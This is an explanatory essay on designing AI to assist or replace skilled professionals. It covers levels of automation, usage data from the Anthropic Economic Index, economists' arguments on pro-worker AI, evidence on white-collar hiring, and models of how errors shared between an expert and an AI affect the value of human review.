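# Designing AI to work with skilled professionals: assisting experts or replacing them

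## What assisting and replacing an expert mean

AI systems now do part of the work of doctors, programmers, lawyers, teachers and other people with long training. Whoever builds or deploys such a system has to decide what the AI does, what the expert does, and how work passes between them. Most discussion of that choice uses two terms, *augmentation* and *automation*. Augmentation means designing AI so that a skilled person works better or faster while still doing a substantive part of the work. Automation means having the AI do an entire task by itself. One piece of software can do both at once, because augmentation describes a person's work and automation describes a task.

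### Tasks, jobs and professions

A radiologist is a doctor who diagnoses disease from X-rays, CT scans and other images. In an ordinary week, she checks whether colleagues have requested the right scans, chooses the settings, reads the images, measures whatever looks abnormal and compares the measurements with last year's. She also dictates reports, phones surgeons about urgent findings, does needle biopsies and teaches trainees.

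Suppose software takes over measuring the nodules in a lung scan. It outlines each nodule, calculates the volume and shows it beside the earlier figure. This is automation of the measuring task, which the radiologist no longer does by hand. For her job as a whole, it is augmentation, because she still works out what the growth means and what to tell the surgeon, but does so sooner and with better measurements. She also has a new task, since someone has to notice when the outline is wrong.

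The answer can change again at the level of the profession. If each radiologist gets through a third more scans, a hospital might clear its backlog, or it might leave a post empty when someone retires. In the second case, the remaining radiologists each have more help than before, but there are fewer of them. The outcome depends mostly on budgets and on how many scans people need, and the designer of the measuring tool controls neither. Economists who favour augmentation because it keeps human skill worth paying for usually have these higher levels in mind.

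*Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030 from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, also represents every job as a bundle of tasks. In the model, for instance, AI leaves some of a nurse's tasks unchanged, augments some, automates others, and creates new ones.

AI's effect on an expert's job depends at least as much on which tasks it takes over as on how many. In a January report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) calculated what would remain of various occupations without the tasks that Claude was already doing. Travel agents would no longer plan complex trips but would still buy tickets and collect payments. Property managers would no longer do the bookkeeping but would still negotiate contracts. Handing over whatever the AI can do would therefore make the travel agent's job duller and the property manager's more demanding. The calculation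 assumes that people stop doing any task they use Claude for, which is often untrue (an agent who plans an itinerary with Claude's help is still planning an itinerary). Even so, it shows why we can't tell much about what happens to an expert by counting automated tasks.

AI rarely takes over a whole job at once. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, matched Claude conversations against a US government database of the tasks that make up each occupation. They found AI use in at least three quarters of the tasks in only about 4 percent of occupations. Among physical therapists' tasks, Claude was used for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment. Use has since spread. Across all its samples up to February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found Claude used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49 percent of jobs.

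### From symbiosis to software agents

The idea of dividing expert work this way dates from 1960, when the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. In 1957 Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. The experimenters had defined their measures differently, so he spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then had his answer in seconds.

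Licklider wanted people to set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, while the computer did the routine work in between, which took most of his time. In the vocabulary above, he proposed to augment scientists by automating some of their tasks. He didn't think the partnership would be permanent, and conceded that machines might one day do most thinking by themselves. He offered symbiosis as the best use of the time before then, which he said might last 10 years or 500.

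Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, popularized the word "augmentation" with *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a trained person and the language, tools and methods that the person uses as a single unit of study. To show how much the tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and he asked how civilization would have developed if people had never had an easier way to write. On this view, a better tool changes how people work as well as how fast. Someone who can easily rearrange a draft will compose it differently. This makes augmentation hard to plan from a list of existing tasks, because the tasks will change.

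By the 1990s ordinary people had computers, and the disagreement had moved to interface design. Pattie Maes of MIT and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated it at two conferences in 1997. Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests and then act for the user without waiting for a command, for example by filtering mail or finding things worth reading. She reasoned that the amount of information was growing, most new users had no training, and nobody could keep doing every step personally. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which the user performs each step by hand. In one of his examples, a house-hunting program, the user drags sliders for price and distance and watches the matching homes appear on a map. He held that people want to predict what a system will do, to feel that they did the work themselves, and to know who is responsible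 when it goes wrong.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than their presentation as opponents suggested. Maes agreed that an agent needs an interface through which its user can understand and control it, and Shneiderman did not object to automation behind an interface that the user controls. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research responded to both with principles for systems in which either the user or the software may take the initiative.

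### Levels of automation

In a 1978 MIT report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the version most designers know. Here are five of its ten levels, applied to the decision of whether to book a follow-up scan for a patient with a small lung nodule.

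| Level | What the computer does | The follow-up scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The radiologist reads the images, decides, and books the scan |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Software proposes a scan in six months; the radiologist books it or doesn't |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Software books the scan when the radiologist clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Software books the scan after an hour unless the radiologist stops it |
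| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Software books the scan or leaves it, and the radiologist has no say |

In a busy department, the step from level 5 to level 6 may be the largest of all, because it changes what happens when the expert doesn't respond. If an emergency calls the radiologist away for the afternoon, the level 5 system books nothing, while the level 6 system books everything it proposed.

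Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added that a system can have a different level of automation for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A CT scanner gathers its images with almost no human help, while the doctor who looks at them may choose the treatment without any automated help.

The scale measures authority over a decision and is much less informative about who did the work. If an AI system drafts a forty-page legal brief and files it when a lawyer clicks "approve", that is level 5, the same as booking one scan. Yet a lawyer who approves the brief after a glance has kept hardly any substantive part in it. A design can therefore leave the expert formally in charge and still not count as augmentation.

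### What usage data record

Since 2025 there has been another way to look at the question, which is to count what people do. The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, and its classification comes from Handa and colleagues, who had Claude itself sort conversations into five patterns. Two of them count as automation:

- *Directive*: the user hands over a complete task with little further exchange, such as putting a technical document into a standard format.
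- *Feedback loop*: the user mainly relays what happened, for example by pasting in each new error message until a script runs.

The other three count as augmentation:

- *Task iteration*: user and Claude refine something together, such as a marketing strategy that the user sends back for more concrete metrics.
- *Learning*: the user asks for an explanation, say of how neural networks work.
- *Validation*: the user does the work and asks Claude to check it.

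Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation.

By this count, augmentation and automation have stayed close to even on Claude.ai, the chat service. In figures Anthropic published in January 2026, augmentation led by 56 percent to 41 in January 2025, fell just behind automation in August, and led again by 52 to 45 in November. Anthropic reported that augmentation rose slightly in February 2026, and the trade site PPC Land put the new figure at 53 percent. That is still the latest overall share, because the newest edition of the Index, from June 2026, keeps the distinction but has no total.

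One reason to treat the figure with caution is that it covers chat, while much delegated work is now done by AI agents, which use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little input along the way. In late 2026, agents can work unattended for hours and sometimes for far longer. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days of largely autonomous work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

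The product seems to affect how much people delegate, even when the work is similar. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's agent for programming, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. Differences between the models explain some of the gap in delegation between the two products, but most of it remained when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. So 53 percent is probably too high an estimate of how often people collaborate with Claude across all its products. Among business customers who connect Claude to their own software, Anthropic counted 77 percent of uses as automation in September 2025, though that share had dropped sharply by February.

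The total also depends on which interactions count as augmentation. Using data from the same Index, *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) reports 78.7 percent augmentation, but this includes feedback loops, which make up 32.5 percent of the interactions. Anthropic classes feedback loops as automation, and under that classification the figure falls to about 46 percent. Either choice is defensible. Anthropic's June edition illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual tone. It is hard to see how this differs from asking for more metrics in a marketing plan, which the original scheme calls task iteration, a form of augmentation.

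Even a perfect classifier would have only the conversation to work from. A lawyer might request a contract clause in one line and then spend the afternoon rewriting it. The request would count as automation because the log contains the directive but not the rewriting. Handa and colleagues acknowledged this limit and thought the true share of augmentation might be higher than their count. They also noted that automating a simple task can strengthen the person who directs the larger piece of work, as in the radiologist's case.

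The June survey fits that reading, though it reflects only users' own impressions. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and found that those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and the most likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic couldn't rule out that people who are enthusiastic about AI simply delegate more. The usage records also show that people don't necessarily do less when Claude produces more. In conversations about the tasks of higher-paid occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in those about lower-paid ones, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

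The opposite error, overlooking a replaced expert because the user was augmented, is easier to miss. Somebody who works out a will with Claude over twenty rounds counts as augmented, but a lawyer may have lost a client. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a similar case at one of the 58 companies whose staff Anthropic interviewed for *Working with AI* (2026). The company decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to run their own queries in SQL, the standard language for getting information out of databases. An executive who revises a query with Claude until it returns the right table is a fair example of task iteration. "Augmentation" is the correct label for the executive, but the conversation log doesn't show that the company decided not to hire an analyst.

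Layoff figures would not count that analyst either. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the position was eliminated. Neely treats these interviews, which a vendor conducted with its own customers, as an indication rather than a full count.

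## The argument for assisting experts and the replies to it

Economists and software designers who want AI to assist experts instead of replacing them don't all have the same reasons. Some care mainly about experts' pay and influence, others about whether the work is any good. Their case combines four claims:

- Experts lose bargaining power once AI can do their work without them.
- Companies, left alone, build too much AI that replaces people and too little that extends what people can do.
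- The right kind of AI makes expertise more valuable and lets more people do expert work.
- Somebody who understands the work has to check it and answer for it.

Someone can accept any of these points without accepting the rest. For example, a health minister who thinks specialists earn too much may still want a doctor to look at patients' scans.

### Bargaining power

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its answers from a human's. In *The Turing Trap*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that the ambition to match people has led to too much AI that imitates them. His argument depends on whether a machine complements a worker or substitutes for one. A bulldozer is a complement that makes its driver worth far more to an employer than someone with a shovel. It is also useless without a driver, so the driver can insist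 on a share of what the two produce. An AI system that does what the worker already does is a substitute, so the employer can pick whichever is cheaper.

A government could tax the owners of such systems and share out the money. Brynjolfsson's "The Turing Trap" is named for his worry that people the economy no longer needs would be unable to stop someone from changing the terms later.

Professionals have had some protection against this, because much of what they know is in their heads. Suppose a partner at a law firm has spent twenty years learning how a particular regulator thinks. The firm can't buy that knowledge outright, so it has to keep paying her. If the firm trains an AI system on her memos, it owns some of that knowledge and keeps it when she leaves. Brynjolfsson expects power over decisions to move with the knowledge.

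He also argues that imitation creates less value. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had built machines to do all the work of his day, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and very cheap pottery, but nothing like modern medicine. Likewise, robot cashiers might have saved bookshops a little money, but Amazon created more value by changing what a bookshop is.

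I̶t̶ is this part of the argument that seems weakest.

The Greek example shows that new goods matter more than cheaper versions of old ones. But automation can also create new goods, as it would if an AI system discovered a drug by itself. Amazon helped readers find books partly by doing what booksellers used to do.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, used cases of this kind to make a general reply in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). London taxi drivers spend years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, and it also let many people with an ordinary driving licence carry passengers for money. Automating one group's task had augmented a larger group. On this view, developers should ask who gains and who loses, and worry less about whether a system copies a human skill.

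Brynjolfsson accepts that automation raises productivity, and average incomes with it. His point about bargaining power is strongest for the people whose work the AI copies. Experts in that position often earn more than the people who gain. Someone whose main concern is inequality could reasonably welcome a system that shifts some bargaining power from specialists to nurses and patients, but would find it harder to welcome if the gains went to the system's owner.

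### What companies choose to build

Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why companies don't choose to assist people on their own, even if doing so creates more value. Researchers like to imitate human skills because a person who can do the task proves that it is possible. Managers find it easier to use a machine for one task than to reorganise the work around it. The US tax code also favours machines over staff. In 2021, the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

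Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, develop this into a policy programme. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only one of the five types of technology they distinguish clearly qualifies.

| Type | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Could rise or fall, since faster work may also sell for less | Ambiguous |
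| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster model of the electric stripper | Could rise or fall, for the same reason | Ambiguous |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-leveling | A blood oximeter lets less expert staff do more | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Fibre optics and occupancy sensors, which electricians must learn to install | Rises | Yes |

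("Labour-augmenting" is the economists' term for making people faster at what they already do, so it covers less than augmentation in general.)

In their longest example, they imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first directs the work so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it, and airlines stop paying for training they no longer need. The second suggests tests, handles the paperwork and helps a trained mechanic with rare faults. Experienced mechanics might have mixed feelings about it, because it also helps novices compete with them. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field where the newly trained mechanics would take work from hardly anyone.

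By this standard, many good AI tools for professionals are ambiguous, and whether they count as pro-worker can depend on how an employer uses them. The US patent office has a search tool called More Like This, which finds documents similar to one an examiner has marked as relevant. Acemoglu and his co-authors tentatively call it pro-worker, assuming that examiners spend the time they save on deeper comparisons. If the office has them process more applications instead, the software may only save labour.

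Acemoglu and his co-authors also offer an explanation for why firms might choose automation even when it is less productive. Workers who are hard to replace can often earn more than they would elsewhere. By making them replaceable, managers can redirect that extra pay to shareholders, and may come out ahead even if total output falls. On the developers' side, they blame business models that already depend on selling automation, and an ideology that says the field's highest goal is to build machines that are better than people at everything.

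This account of a market failure is plausible, but the evidence that the market is failing is weak. The paper concedes that there are no authoritative estimates of how much is invested in each kind of AI, and it relies on anecdotes and an "informal assessment". It also acknowledges that pro-worker tools might be less profitable or not yet feasible.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans argues that the definition itself is contradictory. Expertise commands a high price because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people the same capability will tend to lower that price. Schools also have this effect. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, yet nobody calls universal education bad for workers. Gans adds that a technology's effects are hard to predict, so economists should first identify a cost that the market leaves out of its prices, as it does with pollution. AEI's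 *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) concludes that governments can't steer AI towards helping workers as neatly as the proposal implies.

The contradiction can be avoided when the expertise is new. Big data created work for data scientists, whose skills were scarce and newly useful, and by 2024 there were 246,000 of them in the United States with median earnings of $113,000. But little of the software built for doctors or lawyers creates a new profession. Gans's objection is stronger in these cases, because a tool that helps every lawyer draft better contracts also makes good contracts less scarce.

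The nine policy proposals cover a lot of ground:

- directing AI in health care and education towards helping staff
- building AI expertise in government
- using grants to support worthwhile AI
- fostering competition for excellence
- reducing the tax advantage of equipment over labour
- strengthening competition between private companies
- giving workers a voice
- discouraging "expertise theft"
- loosening occupational licensing

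Changing the tax treatment would address a specific distortion without requiring an official to decide which software is pro-worker. Looser licensing is harder to reconcile with the other proposals if the aim is to protect existing experts. Gans suggests asking a doctor whether it would be pro-worker to abolish medical licences, which help keep doctors' expertise scarce.

### Which tasks the AI takes

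Two jobs show how much the scarcity of a skill affects pay. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the figures Acemoglu and his co-authors cite, a crossing guard typically earns around $40,000 a year and a controller about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

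Autor has long hoped that AI would let more people do better-paid work. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argued that with AI's support, people with some relevant training could make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite professionals. His main example was the nurse practitioner, a nurse whose further training allows her to diagnose illness and prescribe drugs.

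David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) show in *Expertise* that automation's effect on wages and employment depends on which of an occupation's tasks the machine takes over. If it takes over the simpler tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people qualify for it, so wages rise and employment falls. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so wages fall and employment rises. They found both patterns in four decades of US data. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid.

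Using AI to raise the value of expertise can conflict with using it to widen access to expertise. If AI takes over radiologists' measuring and form-filling, their remaining work is more expert, which should raise their pay but also keep more people out of the job. A tool that lets nurses interpret routine scans has the opposite effect. Both are reasonable things to build, and a designer who promises to "help radiologists" could mean either.

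The distinction also helps explain why experts may welcome some tools and oppose others. Hollywood screenwriters readily adopted word processors, which saved them typing. But AI threatened the storytelling that studios pay them for, and it was among the issues in their 2023 strike.

These arguments leave out what clients gain from automation. People once needed extensive expertise to manage an investment portfolio or measure their own blood glucose, as Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledge, and automation has made both cheap and easy. People with diabetes can now take a reading at breakfast without an expert. If designers had insisted on keeping one involved, most patients would have measured less often and paid more. Many people also go without legal advice because they can't afford it, so their realistic alternative to an AI-drafted will may be no will.

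### Checking the work and answering for it

A client may want a lawyer to read a contract even if they don't care about the lawyer's bargaining power. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue for assisting experts on grounds of reliability. Software that acts alone has to be right almost every time, since nobody would accept a robotic surgeon that froze during a bypass. If it advises an expert instead, it can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, because the expert notices the errors.

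A company can be held responsible for work without having an expert check every case. A lift company is responsible for its lifts even though no engineer approves each journey, and a hospital or software company could likewise accept liability for a diagnosis that no doctor had reviewed. The need to hold someone responsible therefore justifies having an expert in every case only if the expert can tell when the AI is wrong.

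Suppose an AI system gives the right diagnosis in 98 cases out of 100 and a doctor, working separately, in 90. If the hospital always follows the doctor when they disagree, it gets 90 right, which is worse than using the system alone. If the doctor approves everything, it gets 98 right and her check adds nothing. The doctor improves on the system only if she is right more often than it is when she overrules it. Experts often don't achieve this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

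*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a recent test of what experts in theoretical physics know that AI does not. Specialists supplied 50 unpublished problems from across the field, each with an answer that was easy to verify and hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less, while an expert from a neighbouring specialty would need considerably longer. One problem, which involved adapting a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, took a co-author of the original calculation about a day.

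OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and no human hints, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3. Without web search, it solved 46. At first its score looked lower because several more of its answers differed from the experts'. When the experts rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors in them, and Astra had been right in each case.

If the expert's answer had always been final, wrong results would have replaced correct ones. But checking eventually worked, because the experts recognised their mistakes once they had a reason to look. They contributed more by being able to follow the argument than by knowing the answer beforehand. This suggests that experts can be useful even where the AI calculates better, although following the argument takes more of their time than simply approving the result.

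Chandra and his co-authors still want experts to guide the agents, but for a different reason. Before there is anything to solve, a physicist has to find a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. The physicist also has to notice when a simpler question would be just as interesting. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at making that kind of change, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details a person would find dull. The researchers describe this as an impression they can't quantify.

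Mathematics partly supports the idea that choosing the question is now the scarcer skill. Agents have solved important open mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people who prompted such work had no formal mathematical training. But mathematicians had already identified Navier–Stokes as important and stated exactly what would count as a solution.

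Medicine and law have fewer questions of that kind. A doctor often has to decide what is wrong with a patient who describes the symptoms badly, and may never learn whether the decision was right. A score on well-defined calculations can't show how well AI makes such decisions, but it does rule out the general claim that experts can be relied on to know more than the AI within their own specialty. Anyone who wants to keep an expert in the process for that reason now has to specify what the expert knows that the AI doesn't, such as what the patient said in the corridor or which risks the client will accept.

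### Missing jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, looks back at the forecast. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products with US regulatory clearance, but radiologists are in such short supply that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. Hinton was right that the software would spread but wrong about the jobs, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Other professions may not have rising demand to protect their jobs.

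The broadest recent warning comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US. According to a summary by Irwin and Brown (2026), *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

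The size of that gap depends on the trend line, which doesn't distinguish the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed after 2019. The researchers themselves name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The timing is also a problem, because white-collar employment was already falling in the months after April 2023, when ChatGPT was less than six months old and few companies had reorganised work around it.

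RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It exists to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). This is a reason to be more cautious about the report's interpretation than about its job counts.

Comparisons between industries are more informative than a national trend. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, while it barely moved in the economy as a whole. A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), found an immediate and lasting drop in the hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Employment of that age group in those industries and states fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

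These results make it harder to blame the economy in general, but other causes could have affected the same industries. Software companies, for example, adopted AI early, but they had also hired heavily during the pandemic and depend on cheap borrowing. Remote work is another possible cause, since it makes novices harder to train. According to McKinsey Quarterly, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that remote work accounts for much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford, concludes that AI has probably had little effect on total employment but may be partly to blame for graduates' difficulties.

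AI could also be affecting pay rather than employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations using the Anthropic Economic Index. In occupations with high AI use, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable change in employment and no significant effect on top earners. Established professionals may so far have kept the bargaining power that Brynjolfsson expected them to lose. But averages over whole occupations could easily hide difficulties for people trying to enter them.

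Even strong evidence that AI had reduced hiring would not show whether designers should assist experts or replace them, because both approaches could produce the same employment figures. A law firm might hire fewer graduates because an AI agent now does the document review, or because its senior lawyers can do it themselves with an excellent AI assistant.

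## Dividing the work between the expert and the AI

To choose between those two arrangements, the firm has to look at the steps in document review. Somebody finds the important clauses in each contract, decides whether they are a problem for this client, and works out what to ask for instead. An AI system may find clauses more reliably than any lawyer at the firm and still lack the information that the client has just lost its insurance and can no longer accept unlimited liability.

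The firm can divide the work in five steps:

1. List the tasks, in pieces small enough to hand over separately.
2. Estimate how well the lawyer and the AI each do every task alone.
3. Check whether they go wrong on the same cases.
4. Put a price on each kind of error, and on the lawyer's time.
5. Give each task to one of them, to both, or to one or the other depending on the type of case.

To make the estimates, the firm needs to test both its lawyers and the AI on a sample of its own past contracts for which it has answers it trusts. Published accuracy figures are a poor substitute. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review of AI that reads breast X-rays, gives an average score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the score in a new screening programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96, and neither the age nor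 the design of the studies explains the spread.

### Shared mistakes

Suppose a law firm asks an experienced lawyer and an AI system, separately, whether each of the same 1,000 contracts contains a clause that the client should refuse. The lawyer is right about 850 contracts and the AI about 900. Whether the firm gains anything by using both depends on how often they get the same contracts wrong.

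| | Errors are independent | Both err on the same 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 765 | 830 |
| Only the AI right | 135 | 70 |
| Only the lawyer right | 85 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 80 |
| Disagreements | 220 | 90 |
| Disagreements they must settle correctly to beat the AI | more than 135 (61%) | more than 70 (78%) |

Errors are independent if the lawyer is no more likely to err on contracts the AI gets wrong than on any others. In that case, the lawyer and the AI disagree about 220 contracts, the only ones where a second opinion can change the result. Both are right about 765, so the pair must get more than 135 of the 220 right to beat the AI's 900. The firm would get exactly 135 of them right, or 61 percent, by siding with the AI every time.

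In practice, the same badly drafted clause may well mislead both the lawyer and the AI. If they share 80 errors, they disagree about only 90 contracts and must settle more than 70 of those correctly to beat the AI alone. Suppose the lawyer gets 80 percent of the disagreements right after a second look. With independent errors, the pair gets 941 contracts right, 41 more than the AI alone. With 80 shared errors, they get 902 right, so the firm has paid a lawyer to read 1,000 contracts and gained two correct answers. If the lawyer makes all 100 of the AI's mistakes, the review can't improve on the AI's answers, because the AI is right whenever they disagree.

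Agreement between the lawyer and the AI is also weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. When their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 2 percent of the cases where they agree. When they share 80 errors, the figure rises to 9 percent, and nobody at the firm has a reason to check those contracts again because the lawyer and the AI agreed.

### The cost of errors and the type of case

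So far we have counted every mistake equally, but a lawyer who flags a harmless clause wastes an hour, while one who misses a bad clause may cost the client a lot of money. Suppose the lawyer's 150 errors are 10 missed clauses and 140 false alarms, and the AI's 100 errors are 30 missed clauses and 70 false alarms. The AI is more accurate, but if a missed clause costs more than three and a half times as much as a false alarm, the lawyer's errors cost less in total. The firm could also set the AI to flag more contracts, so that it misses fewer bad clauses but raises more false alarms, and then compare again.

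The firm can often do better by dividing the contracts between the AI and the lawyer than by having both read all of them. Suppose 700 of the contracts follow standard forms and 300 are individually negotiated. The AI is right about 680 of the standard contracts and 220 of the negotiated ones, and the lawyer about 590 and 260, so their totals are still 900 and 850. If the AI takes the standard contracts and the lawyer takes the rest, they get 940 right. That is almost exactly what the lawyer achieved by reading everything and settling 80 percent of the 220 disagreements correctly, but now the lawyer reads only 300 contracts.

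This works only if somebody can tell the types apart without reading the contracts closely, and if the firm has tested enough of each type to trust the difference. A split that looks good on 30 negotiated contracts could easily be luck. Few of the experiments in the pooled analysis by Vaccaro and her co-authors divided the work, so most of their evidence about teams comes from people and AI judging the same case.

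### A model of overlapping knowledge

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of what happens when an expert and an AI system know some of the same things. One of their examples is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1 percent of those who don't. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5 percent chance that the patient is ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83 percent, which can justify a treatment that a single flag could not.

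But the AI may have raised its flag because of the same blood test that the doctor had already read. If so, the flag adds no information, and the chance is still about 6.5 percent. A doctor who mistakes it for an independent second opinion will put the chance at 83 percent and may treat a healthy patient. Counting shared evidence twice in this way is called *correlation neglect*.

The main model concerns estimates of a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, instead of yes-or-no flags. The cost of an error is its square, so large errors matter much more than small ones. Beyond that, Amin and colleagues assume the following:

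- Evidence comes in a large pool of *cues*, small independent pieces of information that are all equally useful. The expert has some and the AI has some, and each of them averages what it has.
- More cues mean higher *precision*, so that estimates scatter less around the truth. The expert's precision is $\tau_H$ and the AI's is $\tau_A$, while $\tau_0$ is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand.
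- The expert already has a share $\lambda$ of the AI's cues. This is the *overlap*, and it runs from 0 to 1.
- The expert knows how precise both sides are but combines the two estimates as if the overlap were zero.

The average cost of error is then $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$ for the expert alone and $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$ for the AI alone. For an expert who uses the AI, it is

$$\frac{T+2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}.$$

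Here $T$ is the sum of the three precisions, and the term with $\lambda$ in it is the penalty for overlap. Without overlap it vanishes, and the expert with the AI does better than either alone. With overlap it eventually outweighs what the expert adds. Proposition 5 of the paper gives the AI precision at which this happens, the *automation threshold*:

$$\tau_{\text{auto}}=b+\sqrt{b^2+\frac{\tau_H(\tau_0+\tau_H)}{2\lambda}},\qquad\text{where } b=\frac{\tau_H}{4\lambda}-\frac{\tau_0}{2}$$

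Above this threshold, the AI makes smaller errors alone than the expert does with its help. For an expert whose own cues are worth as much as the shared background knowledge ($\tau_H=\tau_0=1$), the formula gives these results:

| Overlap | The AI alone is best once its precision exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.56 times the expert's |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times the expert's |
| 0.75 or more | the expert's own |

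When overlap is above one half, a weak AI also makes the expert perform worse. At an overlap of two thirds, for example, the AI does harm until it has about two thirds of her precision. At an overlap of 0.75 or more, the two together never outperform both the expert alone and the AI alone, however able the AI is.

An expert who correctly allowed for the overlap would face no such threshold, because she would use whatever was new in the AI's estimate and never do worse than the AI alone. In the model, automation does better only because people combine evidence badly. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

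Designers could raise the threshold by making double counting less likely. An interface might show the doctor which part of the AI's assessment comes from the scan she has already read. Amin and colleagues also suggest training experts to notice shared evidence, and reducing the overlap itself by training AI systems to predict what experts miss instead of what they already know. The expert can also reduce the overlap by spending the time gathering evidence the AI can't get, for example by examining the patient. The threshold also rises with the expert's knowledge. At an overlap of one half, doubling her precision raises it from 1.41 to 3.

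The model makes a large omission by ignoring the cost of the expert's time. Even a perfectly rational doctor might add so little to a strong AI system that a hospital would do better to have her see another patient. So automation probably becomes worthwhile earlier than the formula implies.

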